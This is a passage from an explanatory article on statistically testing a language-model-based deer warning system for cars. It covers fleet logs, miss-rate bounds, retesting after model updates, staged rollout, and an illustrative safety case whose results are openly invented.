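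A deer warning is easier to test, because its failures are more common than fatal crashes. If a car encounters one animal per 1,000 hours of driving, 300 encounters take 300,000 hours. A fleet of 10,000 customers who each drive 300 hours a year would cover that in about five weeks, but would need four and a half years for 13,500 encounters. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't prove safety by test driving alone, and the same is true of a deer warning that has to work for every species in every light.

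Another problem with silent running is that the log contains the warnings the system would have given but not the deer it missed, so a carmaker that checked only the log would find no misses. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a paper on medical research, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a report that they found none. Reviewing random video wouldn't help much, because if each animal is in view for four seconds, only one four-second clip in 900,000 would show one.

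The cars therefore need another source of evidence, such as hard braking, reports from drivers or a thermal camera on part of the fleet. If the thermal camera finds 200 animals and the warning system reports 190 of them, the estimated miss rate is 5%, with an upper bound of about 8%. The true rate could be higher, because animals that both systems missed, such as a deer behind tall grass, don't appear in either count.

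Silent running can't show whether drivers would brake, ignore the warnings or come to rely on them, because the drivers don't hear them. Testing this requires simulator studies and, later, a trial with a small group of drivers who hear the warnings.

### Step 7: Repeat the tests after every update

A new language model may word warnings differently or leave some out, even if it is better on average. Hildebrandt and colleagues compared three versions of openpilot on the same 4.6 million images, a comparison that needs no labels. In 2% of the images, the steering angles from two versions differed by more than 45 degrees, so at least one version was probably wrong.

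The carmaker can do the same with its stored recordings. If the old and new models give different warnings in 2% of 13,500 encounters, people have to review only 270. If the new model reports every deer that the old one reported, the rule of three puts the share of newly missed deer below about 0.02%. But the comparison doesn't reveal deer that both models miss, so the carmaker still needs the original labels. Engineers also have to measure the delay again on the car's own computer, and a new camera would require new recordings.

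Frequent retesting gradually makes the test set less useful, because developers fix whatever failed last time and the system becomes tuned to the recordings in it. Adding new recordings for each major update prevents this. If the model runs in the cloud, the carmaker also needs a contract that stops the supplier from replacing it without notice.

A staged release limits the damage from anything the tests missed. Suppose 1,000 cars get the update first. At 300 hours a year each, they drive about 5,800 hours a week, so the permitted rate would mean about six false alarms a week. If the update tripled the rate, there would be about 17, and the carmaker could stop the release within a week or two.

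Cars in use can also show whether the warnings prevent crashes. Puppala and colleagues cite a 1 in 128 chance that an American driver will hit an animal in a given year. If a carmaker switched the warnings on in 10,000 randomly chosen cars and left them silent in another 10,000, about 78 cars in the silent group would hit an animal in a year. If the warnings halved the risk, the other group would have about 39 such crashes, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting a 10% reduction would take nearly 200,000 cars in each group.

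### A short safety case

Suppose the carmaker has finished the first six steps. The results here are invented, and each upper bound has 95% confidence:

| Claim tested | Result | Upper bound | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, daylight and dusk | 1 in 500 encounters | 0.9% | Yes |
| Misses, night | 9 in 300 encounters | 5.2% | No |
| Harmful misidentification, daylight and dusk | 0 in 499 warnings | 0.6% | Yes |
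| Late warnings, daylight and dusk | 0 in 499 warnings | 0.6% | Yes |
| False alarms, daylight and dusk | 2 in 7,000 hours | 0.9 per 1,000 hours | Yes |

The carmaker can't claim that the system works at night. Nearly all of the recorded animals were deer, so the results also provide little evidence about moose, boar, horses or cattle. The carmaker has to narrow the top claim to match the evidence: "In daylight and at dusk, on dry roads outside towns and at up to 90 km/h, this version of the system misses fewer than 1% of deer and gives fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours."

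These recordings came from forests that were not in the training data, and the other tests also support applying the results to new roads. In the error-injection tests, no short gap in detection stopped the warning. The track tests confirmed the delay, and the silent fleet had a similar false-alarm rate on ordinary journeys.

A safety case should also list the reasons to doubt it. All of the forests might be in one country. The labellers might have missed deer that the thermal camera didn't detect. The 500 encounters might include some of the same animals twice, which would make the true upper bound higher than 0.9%. An independent assessor would look for more such problems and could ask for further tests. If the carmaker replaces the language model, the claim doesn't apply to the new version until it has passed Step 7.

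After the failure at night, the carmaker has to choose between switching the system off after dark and selling a warning that may miss one deer in 20. Most collisions with deer happen at dawn, at dusk or at night, according to Puppala and colleagues, so switching the system off would remove it for many of the hours when drivers need it most. If the carmaker does switch it off, the car has to show the driver that it is off, because the driver may otherwise assume that no warning means the road is clear.
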